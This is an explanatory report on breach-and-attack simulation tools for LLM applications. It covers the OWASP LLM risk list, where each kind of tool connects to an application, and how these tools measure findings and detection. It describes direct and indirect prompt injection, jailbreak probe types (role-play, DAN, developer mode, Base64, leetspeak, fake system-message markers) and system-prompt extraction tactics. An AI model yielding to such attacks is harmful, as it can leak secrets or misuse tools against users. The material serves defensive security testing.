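# Breach-and-attack simulation for large language model applications: what it tests, how its probes work, and what it misses

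## Breach-and-attack simulation and the parts of an LLM application

Breach-and-attack simulation (BAS) is software that repeatedly runs safe versions of known cyberattacks against an organisation's own systems to test whether its defences prevent or detect them. The method was first developed for office networks, staff computers and web servers. Vendors now also apply it to large language model (LLM) applications, which combine an LLM with prompts, retrieved data, tools, filters and an interface. Examples include a shop's support chatbot and a program that summarises a lawyer's incoming email.

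### Testing the defences of a network

A company can own good security products and still not know whether they work. Someone may have switched off a firewall rule during an outage and forgotten about it, or alerts may go to an inbox that nobody opens. Breach-and-attack simulation (BAS) checks for such failures by running harmless versions of attacks and recording what happens. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, lists the products whose responses BAS tools check: security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from across an organisation and raises alerts; endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors individual computers for hostile activity; and the web application firewall (WAF), which screens requests to a website.

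Schneider's explainer for IBM, *What is breach and attack simulation?*, describes the usual sequence. An operator picks a scenario from a dashboard, such as ransomware, phishing or the habits of a particular hacking group. The software then places agents (small programs, not necessarily AI) inside the network, where they try to break into protected machines and move from one to the next towards sensitive data. The operator then gets a report on how each security control performed and a ranked list of repairs. The scenarios draw on public catalogues of attacker behaviour, especially MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts techniques that real intruders have used. An operator can also simulate a dishonest employee by giving the tool passwords and inside knowledge.

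Most scenarios therefore replay attacks that someone has already seen. That works well on a network, where a firewall rule handles the same piece of malware the same way from one day to the next.

A run is useful in two ways, as Maiorano points out. It produces a list of findings, each a piece of evidence that an unsafe behaviour occurred, and it generates attack traffic that ought to set off alerts among the staff who monitor the network. A defence may stop an attack without anybody noticing the attempt, and a company may still reasonably worry about that, since the next variant might get through. Maiorano's own measurements on LLM applications count findings.

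BAS overlaps with several older practices. A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses, such as an out-of-date server, and lists them without carrying an attack through. In a penetration test, people try to break into an agreed set of systems by hand and report how far they got. In a red-team exercise, people imitate a real adversary with a goal, and the exercise also tests how the defenders react. BAS borrows the red team's techniques but, as Schneider stresses, runs automatically, so a team can use it in the long gaps between hands-on tests. Schneider also cites an unnamed Gartner report for the claim that BAS uncovers up to 30–50% more vulnerabilities than traditional assessment tools. This is weak evidence even for networks, and it doesn't cover language models.

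Buyers will also see a newer label, "adversarial exposure validation". *Adversarial Exposure Validation Reviews and Ratings*, from the research firm Gartner, defines it as technologies that deliver "consistent, continuous and automated evidence of the feasibility of an attack". Gartner includes the established BAS products in this category, such as those of SafeBreach, AttackIQ, Picus and Cymulate. The category is wider than BAS, since its 75 products include Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers, and several penetration-testing services. Gartner's mandatory features, updated in July 2025, include automatic scheduling, ready-made scenarios that need little or no hacking knowledge, and coverage of several kinds of attack. Its examples of these attacks are malware, email, application infrastructure, and the abuse of applications and identities, with no separate mention of language models.

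Maiorano nonetheless names six vendors that ship LLM modules (AttackIQ, SafeBreach, Cymulate, Picus, Pentera and XM Cyber). According to the preprint, none of them publishes coverage figures by threat type comparable to its own, and their detection logic is closed. For endpoint products, a buyer can at least consult MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which run real attack sequences against vendors' EDR software and score what it detects.

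### One request through a support assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer types: "My kettle arrived broken. Can I have my money back?"

The *interface* is the chat window, which puts the sentence in an ordinary web request and sends it to the shop's server. An attacker can usually bypass the window and send requests straight to the server's address, and BAS tools tend to do the same.

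The request arrives at a *gateway*, which checks who is calling and how often. The gateway is the natural place for budget controls, which limit how many requests a caller may make, how long an answer may run and which models the caller may choose. The request then goes to a *filter*. The simplest kind is a refusal filter, which blocks any request containing a listed phrase or pattern. More elaborate filters use a second model to classify the text. The kettle question passes both the gateway and the filter.

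The application then combines the customer's sentence with everything else the model will receive. Much of this is *hidden context*, text that the customer never sees. According to SecureFlag, a security-training company, it includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, here perhaps "be polite, and pass refunds above £50 to a colleague"), retrieved policy text, and descriptions of the tools that the model can call. Developers have sometimes put passwords there too. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to keep secrets out of it, according to the trade publication SC Media.

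*Retrieval* supplies the facts. The application searches the shop's help articles and order records for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so "money back" can match an article on refunds that doesn't contain those words.

The *model* then receives all these pieces as one long text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. The continuation may be an answer to the customer or a request to use a *tool*, for example to look up order 1182 or issue a refund. Ordinary program code, not the model, carries out the request, with whatever permissions the developers gave the code. It then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. A single message about a kettle can require several passes through the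 model.

Those permissions determine how much harm a bad output can cause. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks gives the example of a tool that only needs to read from a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records (OWASP, 2024).

The last part is the *output renderer*, which turns the model's text into what appears on the customer's screen. It may display links and images, and an answer can do damage just by being displayed. If the browser automatically loads an image from an address the model wrote, that address can carry private data to the server's owner.

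The model is one of eight parts, and the other seven are conventional software. A tool testing the application from outside may be unable to tell whether a polite refusal came from the gateway, the filter or the model.

### What the model changes

Conventional web software defends against malicious input fairly well by keeping commands and data apart. A well-written database query treats the contents of a "name" field as a name even if a visitor types a database command into it. An LLM application has no equally firm boundary. The system prompt, the help article and the customer's sentence all reach the model as text in one stream. The model may therefore treat an attacker's text as trusted instructions instead of material to analyse, as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man explains in its advice to the public.

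Prompt injection exploits this. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions. In one OWASP example, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the application will later feed to the model. In OWASP's example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page causes the model to insert an image link that leaks the user's private conversation. In the shop, an attacker could do this without using the chat, by hiding instructions in a product review that retrieval picks up when another customer asks an ordinary question about kettles.

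OWASP counts a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model set aside its safety rules, as a form of prompt injection. According to an earlier SC Media article, OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, but by 2025 the definition distinguished direct from indirect injection and covered RAG and images. A test suite for prompt injection can still cover only the earlier, narrower idea. For instance, all six of Maiorano's prompt injection probes (scripted attack attempts) are prompts sent to a chat address, and none plants anything in a document.

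OWASP is unsure that foolproof prevention exists. It recommends, among other measures, regular penetration tests and breach simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user. Under that approach, testers check what the rest of the application allows once an attacker has misled the model.

The other difficulty is that the same request can get different answers. At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and most applications draw from them at random, so a prompt that fails at noon may succeed a minute later with nothing changed. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

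$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attack works one time in twenty, a single run will miss it 95% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 99.4% chance of getting through. A clean report from one nightly run is therefore much weaker evidence of security for an LLM application than for a firewall.

Developers can reduce the randomness, and a researcher can remove it by testing something simpler than a model. Maiorano did this in the preprint's main experiment, which used four small scripted servers as targets. For each server, the counts were identical in all ten repetitions. Maiorano warns against expecting the same stability from applications that use real models.

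### The OWASP list and its two numberings

Tools and studies in this field mostly sort their probes by the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP published the first version in August 2023, the 2025 edition in November 2024, and the 2026 edition in August 2026. The ranking is based mainly on a vote among practitioners, though in the latest edition recorded incidents count for a quarter of it.

The meanings in this table summarize OWASP's 2025 text, SC Media's summary and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which covers the new edition. Probes can test only some of the ten entries.

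| Category | Meaning | No. in 2025 | No. in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes personal, confidential or proprietary data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or component is unsafe or carries an attacker's changes | 3 | 4 |
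| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that shapes the model or its retrieval | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use brings outages, large bills or theft of the model by copying | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Wrong but credible output leads a person or a program to act on it | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | An attacker extracts system prompts, tool descriptions or other text not meant for users | 7 | 8 |
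| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the retrieval store let an attacker plant passages or infer other customers' data | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Published versions of the 2026 order differ. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition on its web page without listing the ranks. The order above is from an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give the same order. OWASP's September announcement (2026) also includes a supporter's statement that puts excessive agency third. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has a table that instead puts output handling sixth and unbounded consumption tenth. The article's text contradicts this table, since it has output handling dropping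 to tenth and unbounded consumption rising four places, which moves it from tenth to sixth.

Only the first two categories kept their numbers, and many tools and studies still use the 2025 numbering, so a label such as "LLM06" is now ambiguous without a year. Maiorano's preprint, which predates the new edition by about two months, uses the 2025 numbering. It reports that only the full set of defences closed LLM06, meaning excessive agency. A reader using the 2026 list would mistake this for a result about unbounded consumption, which budget controls alone closed in the same experiment.

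## How a simulation runs and where it connects to the application

An operator starts a run by giving the tool an application's address. The tool sends attacks to that address, reads the replies and records which attacks worked. Maiorano's engine is a good example because the preprint describes each step and the test servers and probes are public, although the engine itself is proprietary.

The engine has 25 agents, each a module that sends one family of attacks as ordinary web requests. They work from outside, unlike the agents of network BAS. Seventeen carry out conventional web attacks, such as slipping database commands into a form field. Two run older prompt injection tests, and two look for mistakes typical of AI-written code. Maiorano added the remaining four for LLM risks: jailbreaks, leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency and unbounded consumption.

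### From an address to a list of findings

The simulation tool first has to find the application's chat endpoint, the server address that accepts chat requests. Its path varies between applications, so Maiorano's engine checks five common ones (`/chat`, `/api/chat`, `/v1/chat/completions`, `/llm` and `/completions`). It also checks paths such as `/tools` and `/functions`, where some applications list the tools their model can call.

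This step can fail unnoticed. If the shop keeps its support assistant at an unusual address or behind a customer login, no chat probe reaches the model, and a tool that doesn't check for this will report a clean result. A small open-source scanner on PyPI, the public index of Python software, reports what it could not reach instead of marking it as passed. Another approach is to explore the site as a visitor would. The security company Rapid7 sells a web scanner whose crawler (a program that follows links and fills in forms) also chats with any chatbots on the site, according to Rapid7's *Introducing AI Attack Coverage in Exposure Command*.

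The simulation then runs its probes, which are either passive or active. A passive probe only examines what the server discloses to everyone, such as its encryption settings, cookies and headers. An active probe sends a request meant to trigger a weakness. All 17 of Maiorano's LLM probes are active, and they probably have to be, since a server's headers don't show whether the model will reveal its system prompt.

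Maiorano fixed the set of 17 probes before the first run. Each entry in the file names the agent that sends the probe and the expected result from each test server. It also contains a hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the probe. The software checks the hash before sending, so an altered probe causes an error instead of changing the results unnoticed. Without such a check, a difference between one month's report and the next could come from a change in the tool rather than in the application.

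A probe is a stored text template. The engine makes a copy for each chat endpoint and may add variations, such as the same prompt with a different limit on the length of the answer. It then sends the copies one after another from the same IP address, so if one probe sends a burst of requests that uses up the rate limit, the server also rejects the unrelated probes that follow. A complete run took about ninety seconds against the scripted servers. A nightly run against a real application takes longer, because real models answer more slowly, and costs money for each answer.

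Each reply has a three-digit status code, headers, and a body that contains the application's answer. The tool uses these to reach a verdict on whether the probe succeeded. Status codes and simple text patterns are the easiest evidence to check. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for testing LLMs by attacking them, also describes classifiers trained to recognise harmful text and the use of a second LLM as a judge. Rapid7 tries to reduce false alarms by having Amazon's Nova Pro model check its scanner's results, but all of these methods produce some wrong verdicts.

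The tool then sorts the findings, which affects what a manager concludes. Maiorano's engine produced 78 findings against the server with no defences, 40 of which concerned LLM risks. Against the server with every defence, it produced 37, none of which concerned LLM risks. A dashboard showing only the totals would have shown a fall of about half, even though the LLM findings had disappeared. By Maiorano's account, most of the remaining 37 were false alarms from a single conventional detector. Sorting can also go wrong without changing the total. One agent tests for both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, and an early version of the software filed all of that agent's findings under prompt leakage, so the counts for both risks were wrong.

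Finally, the team fixes the application and runs the same probes again. A talk abstract on the page for SANS's *SEC536*, a course on penetration testing of AI systems, describes this as a routine part of releasing software. The first run often fails, the team adds or tightens controls, and it uses the second run to decide whether the new version can go out. According to the abstract, LLM behaviour is inconsistent and false positives happen. Rapid7 offers a replay feature for the same purpose, so that a developer can rerun a recorded attack after changing the code.

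Because a model's answers vary, one clean retest is poor evidence that the repair worked. A team has to send the probe many times before and after the repair and compare how often it succeeds.

### Why findings are not probes

A single probe can produce several findings, because the engine counts every reply that shows unsafe behaviour. Maiorano calculates the maximum for the two probes that try to extract the system prompt. The engine can send each probe to five endpoints and add one follow-up request, so the two could produce up to 2 × 6 = 12 findings. In the experiment they produced only three, even against the server with no defences.

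The other categories had different ratios on the same server:

| What the probes test | Probes | Findings | Findings per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 2.4 |

Maiorano doesn't explain why prompt leakage produced far fewer than twelve findings. Perhaps the test servers answered at only some of the five addresses. This would also fit the jailbreak row, where six probes at five addresses could have produced 30 findings but produced 12.

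Whatever the reason, a count of findings depends partly on how the application's developers laid out its addresses. Suppose that two shops run the same assistant with the same weakness, but one has left three old chat addresses switched on next to the current one. The engine could report four times as many findings for that shop. If its developers then delete the old addresses, the count drops by three quarters and the model is as easy to fool as before. (Closing old addresses is still worth doing, since each is a way in that somebody has to maintain.)

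The counts also don't measure harm. Ten findings of unbounded consumption aren't worse than three leaks of a system prompt if that prompt contains a password. Counts are useful for comparing the same application before and after a change, when it is tested with the same probes. Counts from two vendors' tools are hardly comparable, because each vendor decides what to count as a separate finding.

### Blocked, noticed or neither

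The same run that tests the application can also test the team's monitoring. The team compares the tool's record of what it sent, and when, with the alerts in its SIEM software. The two results are independent, since even an attack that succeeds can trigger an alert.

Maiorano's engine calculates a detection score as a substitute for checking alerts. The preprint defines this score as the fraction of active probes that received a status code in the 400s or 500s, which means the server rejected the request or failed to handle it. Equipment at the edge of a network, such as a web application firewall, can detect these codes without inspecting the conversation.

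The test server with no defences scored 0, as did the one with only a refusal filter. The server with only budget controls scored 9, as did the one with a refusal filter, budget controls, a login on its tool list, and a scrubber for credentials and personal data. The preprint gives no unit for the score, but it is presumably a percentage, since a fraction can't be 9.

The refusal filter scored 0, although it removed 15 of the 40 LLM findings on the fixed set of probes. When it catches a forbidden phrase, it returns a polite sentence with status code 200, the code for a request handled normally, so the refusal is visible only in the text. The score does count rejections by the rate limit, which returns code 429 ("too many requests"), and by the list of permitted models, which returns 403 ("forbidden"). The third budget control, a cap on answer length, probably doesn't affect the score, because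 it lowers an excessive request to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and lets it continue.

An attacker could therefore try a hundred ways to extract the shop's system prompt, and the web server's log would record a hundred successful requests much like the one about the kettle. The developers can fix this fairly easily by having the filter write to a security log whenever it refuses something.

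Maiorano defends the design by arguing that whether the application refused and whether the edge equipment had a chance to react are separate questions. That seems right, but the name "detection score" still overstates what is measured. A 429 code raises the score even if nobody looks at it, while an alert from software that reads the conversation does not. The score shows operators how much attack traffic their edge equipment could have detected, but not whether anyone noticed it or whether the attacks worked.

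The status code also depends on which part of the system refuses the prompt. Shvarts (2025) tested models on Microsoft's Azure cloud for the BAS vendor Cymulate and reports in *Testing LLM Resilience* that Azure's own content filter returned error code 400 for some prompts. A tool connected directly to Azure would count these responses as blocks. But a customer-facing application might well catch the error and show the customer an apology with code 200, and a tool testing the application from outside would then detect no block.

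### Four places to connect

Tools differ in where they connect, and this determines which of the application's eight parts a probe can exercise.

| Part | Live service | Replica of the model's configuration | Network security device | Model tested by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Only if the tool uses the chat window | No | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes | Only if copied | Only if it is the device on test | No |
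| Filter | Yes | The cloud provider's; others only if copied | Only if it is the device on test | The provider's, if any |
| Hidden context | Yes | System prompt; the rest only if copied | No | Only what the tester supplies |
| Retrieval | Yes | Only if copied | No | No |
| Model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tools | Yes, with real effects | Only if copied | No | No |
| Output renderer | Only if the tool uses a browser | No | No | No |

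#### The live service

Maiorano's engine and Rapid7's scanner both send requests to a running application. Maiorano aimed the engine at scripted servers, but it sends requests to them as it would to any web address. Rapid7's scanner has six attack modules with more than 25 techniques in total. Rapid7's announcement describes these features but gives no results, so it is evidence of what the scanner does but not of how well it works.

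Testing the live service is the most realistic option, because probes encounter the same gateway, filters, data and permissions as a real attacker would, but it is also the most dangerous. If a probe gets the shop's assistant to issue a refund, the money leaves the account. If a probe successfully attacks a tool that sends email, an email goes out, perhaps to a customer. Probes for unbounded consumption run up a bill by design.

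Testers can reduce the danger by planting a canary, a harmless marker such as a fake password, and looking for it in the replies, so that a leak exposes nothing of value. They can also log in as an invented customer with an invented order. Maiorano's agent for excessive agency checks whether strangers can read the list of tools. This is much safer than using the tools, but it can't show whether an attacker could get the model to use them.

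#### A replica of the model's configuration

Cymulate sends its probes to a "digital twin", a replica of the customer's LLM on Azure OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock, so that they can't harm the live system. According to Moran's *Test LLM Resilience Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaks*, the product offers between 80 and 90 attack scenarios in four groups: misuse of the model's tools, direct injection, malware generation, and bypassing the boundaries between the model and the systems connected to it.

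In the software Shvarts describes, each scenario is a short YAML settings file paired with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) that defines success. The operator specifies the cloud platform, model, group and scenario, and can add a named jailbreak. A component called a transformer then rewrites the prompt, for example by encoding it or wrapping it in a story. The software sends the result to the model, checks the answer against the pattern, and saves the model, scenario, verdict and reason to a file that opens as a spreadsheet.

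Each jailbreak has a name, so Cymulate can count which ones work on which models. An optional mode runs every scenario with and without a jailbreak, which shows whether the model complied because of the jailbreak or would have complied anyway. The mode can also pick the jailbreak at random. This is useful for finding new weaknesses but a poor way to check a fix, because the second run may not repeat the attack that worked earlier.

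Shvarts refers to hundreds of test combinations but reports only individual examples, without success rates. A Claude model partly complied with one attack, and a GPT-4 model blocked another. Shvarts also lists four ways disguised prompts got past Azure's content filter, with examples in which GPT-4 complied with a malicious request.

How much a replica can show depends on what Cymulate or the customer copies into it. Shvarts's examples involve system prompts and Azure's content filter, so a replica can include those. Neither Shvarts nor Moran says whether a replica also includes the customer's documents, tools and permissions.

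Suppose the shop's replica has only the model and the system prompt. A probe asks for a refund on an order that doesn't exist, and the model writes the command to issue one. The pattern matches, so the tool records a success. In the live application, ordinary program code would receive that command. The code might look up the order, fail to find it and refuse the refund, and the attack would achieve nothing. Or it might issue the refund because nobody added a check. The replica doesn't include this code, so the test can't show which would happen.

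Testing on a replica can also miss attacks completely. If the replica has no product reviews, testers can't hide an instruction in one, and if it has no order records, there is no customer data to leak. A replica also goes out of date. Once a developer edits the application's system prompt, earlier test results describe the old version.

A fuller replica avoids much of this. The shop could copy the whole application, fill it with invented customers, and replace the refund tool with a dummy that records each request and pays nothing. Building the copy and keeping it up to date takes more work, but the simulation would then test the permissions as well as the model.

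Moran also writes that Cymulate's results show which attacks were "prevented, not prevented, detected and not detected", and that the product flags any attack that was stopped in a previous assessment but now succeeds. For a replica, the meaning of "prevented" is clear enough, but "detected" is less clear because a company's monitoring normally watches its live systems, and Moran doesn't explain which alerts count.

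#### A network security device

Keysight, which makes network test equipment, instead tests whether the firewall or other security device between a user and an LLM stops a malicious prompt. Its products BreakingPoint and CyPerf generate the traffic. In January 2025, Keysight announced a prompt injection attack for BreakingPoint in *Understanding Mathematical Functions as a Vector for Text-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* and promised CyPerf versions for the OpenAI, Gemini and Grok models. It promised three more attacks for CyPerf in *Understanding AdvPrompter Prompt Injection Attack*.

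CyPerf reports on a client and a server, with the device under test between them. A counter labelled "Server Allowed" rises above zero if the device let the malicious prompt through, and a matching client counter rises if the expected reply came back. If both are zero, the device blocked the prompt. If only the server's counter is positive, the device let the prompt through but blocked the reply.

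This is the closest of the four to traditional BAS, and the results are easy to interpret because it tests a conventional security product. However, they contain almost no information about the application. The model may refuse a prompt that the device allows, and a device that blocks all of Keysight's attacks does not stop a hidden instruction that reaches the model from the shop's own database. Repeat runs also need some care because the BreakingPoint attack picks a harmful keyword at random each time.

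#### Open-source LLM scanners

The fourth group consists of free tools that researchers and developers use, often on a model by itself. *How to Test for Prompt Injection*, a guide from Evolve Security, describes NVIDIA's garak as a scanner that checks models for many known failures, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage. The guide recommends using garak for broad coverage before more focused tests by hand. Maiorano puts garak at about 140 probes, roughly eight times the number in the preprint's main experiment.

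PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red teams, supports attacks that unfold over several messages. Purpura and colleagues explain that single messages are a reasonable test for an application with no memory, but have limited effect on one that relies on the conversation's history, because some attacks only work after several turns. If the shop's assistant uses a customer's earlier messages, a scanner that starts a new conversation for every probe will miss those attacks.

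Promptfoo users list the tests they want in a settings file. Each test is a plug-in, and a shorthand selects groups of plug-ins by their place in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK. Some of the plug-ins in Promptfoo's documentation test what the model will write, such as whether it will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. A shop would be embarrassed if its assistant explained how to make drugs, but the answer would not expose customer data or issue a refund. A report that combines such failures with security findings therefore needs careful reading.

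A user can connect many of these scanners to a complete application instead of a bare model, and the results then cover whichever parts the requests reach. Some risks can't be tested through a chat endpoint. The scanner on PyPI sends requests to test for prompt injection, information disclosure and excessive agency, but to test for supply chain risk it needs a copy of the application's code so that it can read the list of third-party packages.

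### What the other vendors and MITRE offer

Cymulate's LLM scenarios still appear to be in a "private preview" for existing customers. Moran's page, marked as updated on October 1, 2026, describes them that way, but the wording may be out of date, since Shvarts's 2025 post has the same sentence.

There is much less information about AttackIQ, SafeBreach, Picus and Pentera. Maiorano's references for their LLM modules are general platform or product pages and, for Picus, a glossary. In an entry for The Hacker News's awards (2026), Picus claims to test "AI applications and LLM deployments" for prompt injection and for ways around their guardrails. The entry is advertising and doesn't explain where the tests connect or how the software evaluates them. A SiliconANGLE report (2026) describes the conventional side of Picus's product, which tests what a company's endpoint, SIEM and firewall software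 blocks and detects, supplies fixes and then tests again.

Pentera (2025) announced that its software uses AI to write and adapt attacks on web applications, which is different from attacking an application that contains an LLM. Both kinds of product can be labeled "AI-powered security validation", so a buyer should ask whether the AI is the attacker or the target.

In early 2023, MITRE released Arsenal, a plug-in for its free attack-simulation tool Caldera that adds attacks on AI systems, according to a MITRE fact sheet. The abilities listed in MITRE's *Arsenal* date from June 2023 and concern an earlier generation of machine learning, so the plug-in is not a ready-made BAS tool for chatbots. These abilities search a computer for saved models in the TensorFlow format, find servers that run the model-hosting program TorchServe, and attack image classifiers.

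Unlike the other tools, Arsenal works from inside the network, on a machine that the attacker has already reached. Its tests might be useful to a company that hosts its own models, since a thief could copy the model files. The shop rents its model from a cloud provider, so it has no such files to steal. Caldera doesn't include Arsenal by default. As of November 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to Arsenal's code as August 7, 2023.

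In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a MITRE project has written its first scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, as scripts that let the user choose the model. As of May 2026, the public release and the new Caldera plug-ins were still planned. AttackIQ is one of the companies that contributed to the project, which suggests interest in the subject but doesn't show what its own product can test.

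## Probes that send text to the model

Eleven of Maiorano's 17 probes send text to a chat endpoint and check the reply for signs that the attack worked. Six are jailbreaks, two try to extract the system prompt, and three try to obtain sensitive data. Nayan, Ji and colleagues treat these as separate aims in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). An attacker may use a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, but success at one doesn't mean success at the other.

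The preprint gives each probe a label of a few words. Attacks with these labels usually work as follows:

| Aim | Probe | What the request does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Role-play | Asks the model to act as a character who has no rules |
| Jailbreak | Grandmother story | Presents a forbidden request as a sentimental favour |
| Jailbreak | Developer mode | Claims that the model is in a testing mode with its rules switched off |
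| Jailbreak | Base64 | Writes the request in an encoding that the model must first decode |
| Jailbreak | Leetspeak | Replaces letters with digits that look like them |
| Jailbreak | System-message marker | Imitates the formatting that introduces the developer's instructions |
| Prompt extraction | Verbatim request | Asks for the system prompt word for word |
| Prompt extraction | Reverse-engineering | Tries to reconstruct the system prompt |
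| Data disclosure | Planted key | Tries to obtain a fake API key (a password that programs use) |
| Data disclosure | Personal record | Tries to obtain an invented social security number and card number |
| Data disclosure | Training-data marker | Tries to make the model reproduce a string from its training data |

### Jailbreaks and direct injection

The six jailbreak probes test for at least three different weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and to give the system prompt priority over the user. Role-play, the grandmother story and developer mode test whether a story can persuade a model to act against that training.

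A request encoded in Base64 or leetspeak can get past a refusal filter because it doesn't contain the phrases the filter looks for, but a capable model can still work out what it means. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a similar gap between languages. Developers tune most guardrails on English, so a request in Japanese, German or a mixture of languages may get past a filter that would catch the English version.

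The marker probe tests for a flaw in the application's code. Special markers in the text that a chat model receives show where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins. If the application copies a user's message into that text without neutralising imitation markers, the model may mistake part of the message for the developer's instructions. The flaw resembles the one that lets attackers run database commands by typing them into form fields, and developers can fix it in much the same way.

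The best-known form of direct injection tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Maiorano's description of the jailbreak agent includes such a prompt, but none of the six probes in the published list is labeled that way, though one of them may contain the wording. Buyers who want to know what a tool covers should ask for the probes themselves, because even a careful description can differ from the list.

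The criterion for a successful probe depends on the target. Maiorano's undefended server is a script that repeats its input, so it can't play a character or break a rule. A jailbreak finding against it presumably means little more than that nothing blocked the prompt. With a real model, the tester needs a task whose completion is easy to see, preferably one that breaks a rule important to the application. The shop's assistant must pass refunds above £50 to a colleague, so a useful probe would request an £80 refund as part of a role-play and check whether the assistant approves it.

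Srivastava and colleagues propose reporting two attack success rates for a bank's chatbot, one for probes about banking and one for probes about anything else, because a combined rate could mislead. The same split would suit any application with a narrow purpose.

A successful jailbreak doesn't show that an attacker can reach a customer's data or move money, since that also depends on the application's permissions. A failed jailbreak is also hard to interpret. The role-play prompt in Maiorano's set is a version of "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), which has circulated since ChatGPT's first months, so model developers have had years to train against it. A model that doesn't answer an encoded request may simply have been unable to decode it.

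### Extracting the system prompt

The simplest extraction probe asks the assistant to print its instructions. Nayan and colleagues describe less obvious prompts that give the model a half-finished sentence to complete, or tell it to repeat a template in which the system prompt would naturally appear. They also describe extraction over several messages. For example, one message might ask what guidelines the assistant follows, and a later one might ask for the exact wording of one of them. Each question could come from a curious customer, but together the answers may reveal most of the prompt.

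A probe that tries to extract the system prompt can succeed by getting an exact copy, a near copy or a paraphrase. An exact copy is easy to detect if the tester owns the application and knows the real prompt. Paraphrases are harder to detect, partly because some of them are harmless. For example, if a customer asks about the refund limit and the assistant says it is £50, the assistant has disclosed a line of its instructions while answering a legitimate question.

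Maiorano's experiment shows that the engine can recognise a leak, but it doesn't measure how readily models leak their prompts, because the undefended server prints its system prompt whenever a request contains the word "verbatim". In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 working applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe. They sent each application a set of public extraction prompts, repeating every prompt ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%.

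Yang and colleagues didn't know the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. Otherwise, they required at least seven of the ten replies to have consistent content, and two researchers had to agree that the content was a leak. This rule could accept a prompt that the model had consistently made up, or miss a real leak. A query that extracts the prompt half the time would reach seven out of ten in about 17% of trials, but an attacker needs it to work only once. The applications came from platforms where people build assistants with little or no code, so the figures may not apply to a company that has built its own filters.

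About 52% of the applications that leaked had system prompts telling the model not to reveal its instructions, so such an instruction appears to be a weak defence.

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which would help a competitor copy it. Only 1.6%, from roughly 17 applications, contained access secrets such as API keys. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt. A simulation that reports "system prompt leaked" without checking for such secrets does not distinguish the travel planner's prompt from one that contains only harmless instructions about manners.

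Maiorano's two extraction probes target only the system prompt. To cover the wider 2026 category of hidden context exposure, a tester would also try to extract retrieved policy text and tool descriptions, and would need to know their contents to recognise a leak.

### Planted secrets

Disclosure probes look for data the customer isn't entitled to see. What a canary tests depends on where testers plant it. A fake key in the system prompt tests whether an attacker can get the model to reveal its hidden context, while a fake address in an order belonging to another invented customer tests whether the application's code keeps customers' records apart. The second test matters more in the shop, because the assistant needs access to order records to do its job.

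Maiorano's servers have no order records to keep separate. The undefended server returns canaries from a script, so the planted-key and personal-record probes, like the extraction probes, test whether the engine can detect a leak.

In the training-data probe, Maiorano labels the marker as a canary for the developer kit of Stripe, a payments company. But a shop that rents its model can't plant anything in the training data, and a model may generate a string that looks like a Stripe key without having memorised one. A company that trains a model on its own documents can run a better test by putting one random string in the training data, keeping a similar string out, and checking whether the model reproduces only the first.

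A good canary is a long random string that the tester uses in only one place. There are $36^{12}$, or about 4.7 billion billion, possible strings of twelve lower-case letters and digits, so the model is very unlikely to produce the right one by accident. Because each location has its own string, the developer can also tell where a leak came from. The probe mustn't contain the canary, since an application that merely repeats the customer's message would then appear to leak it.

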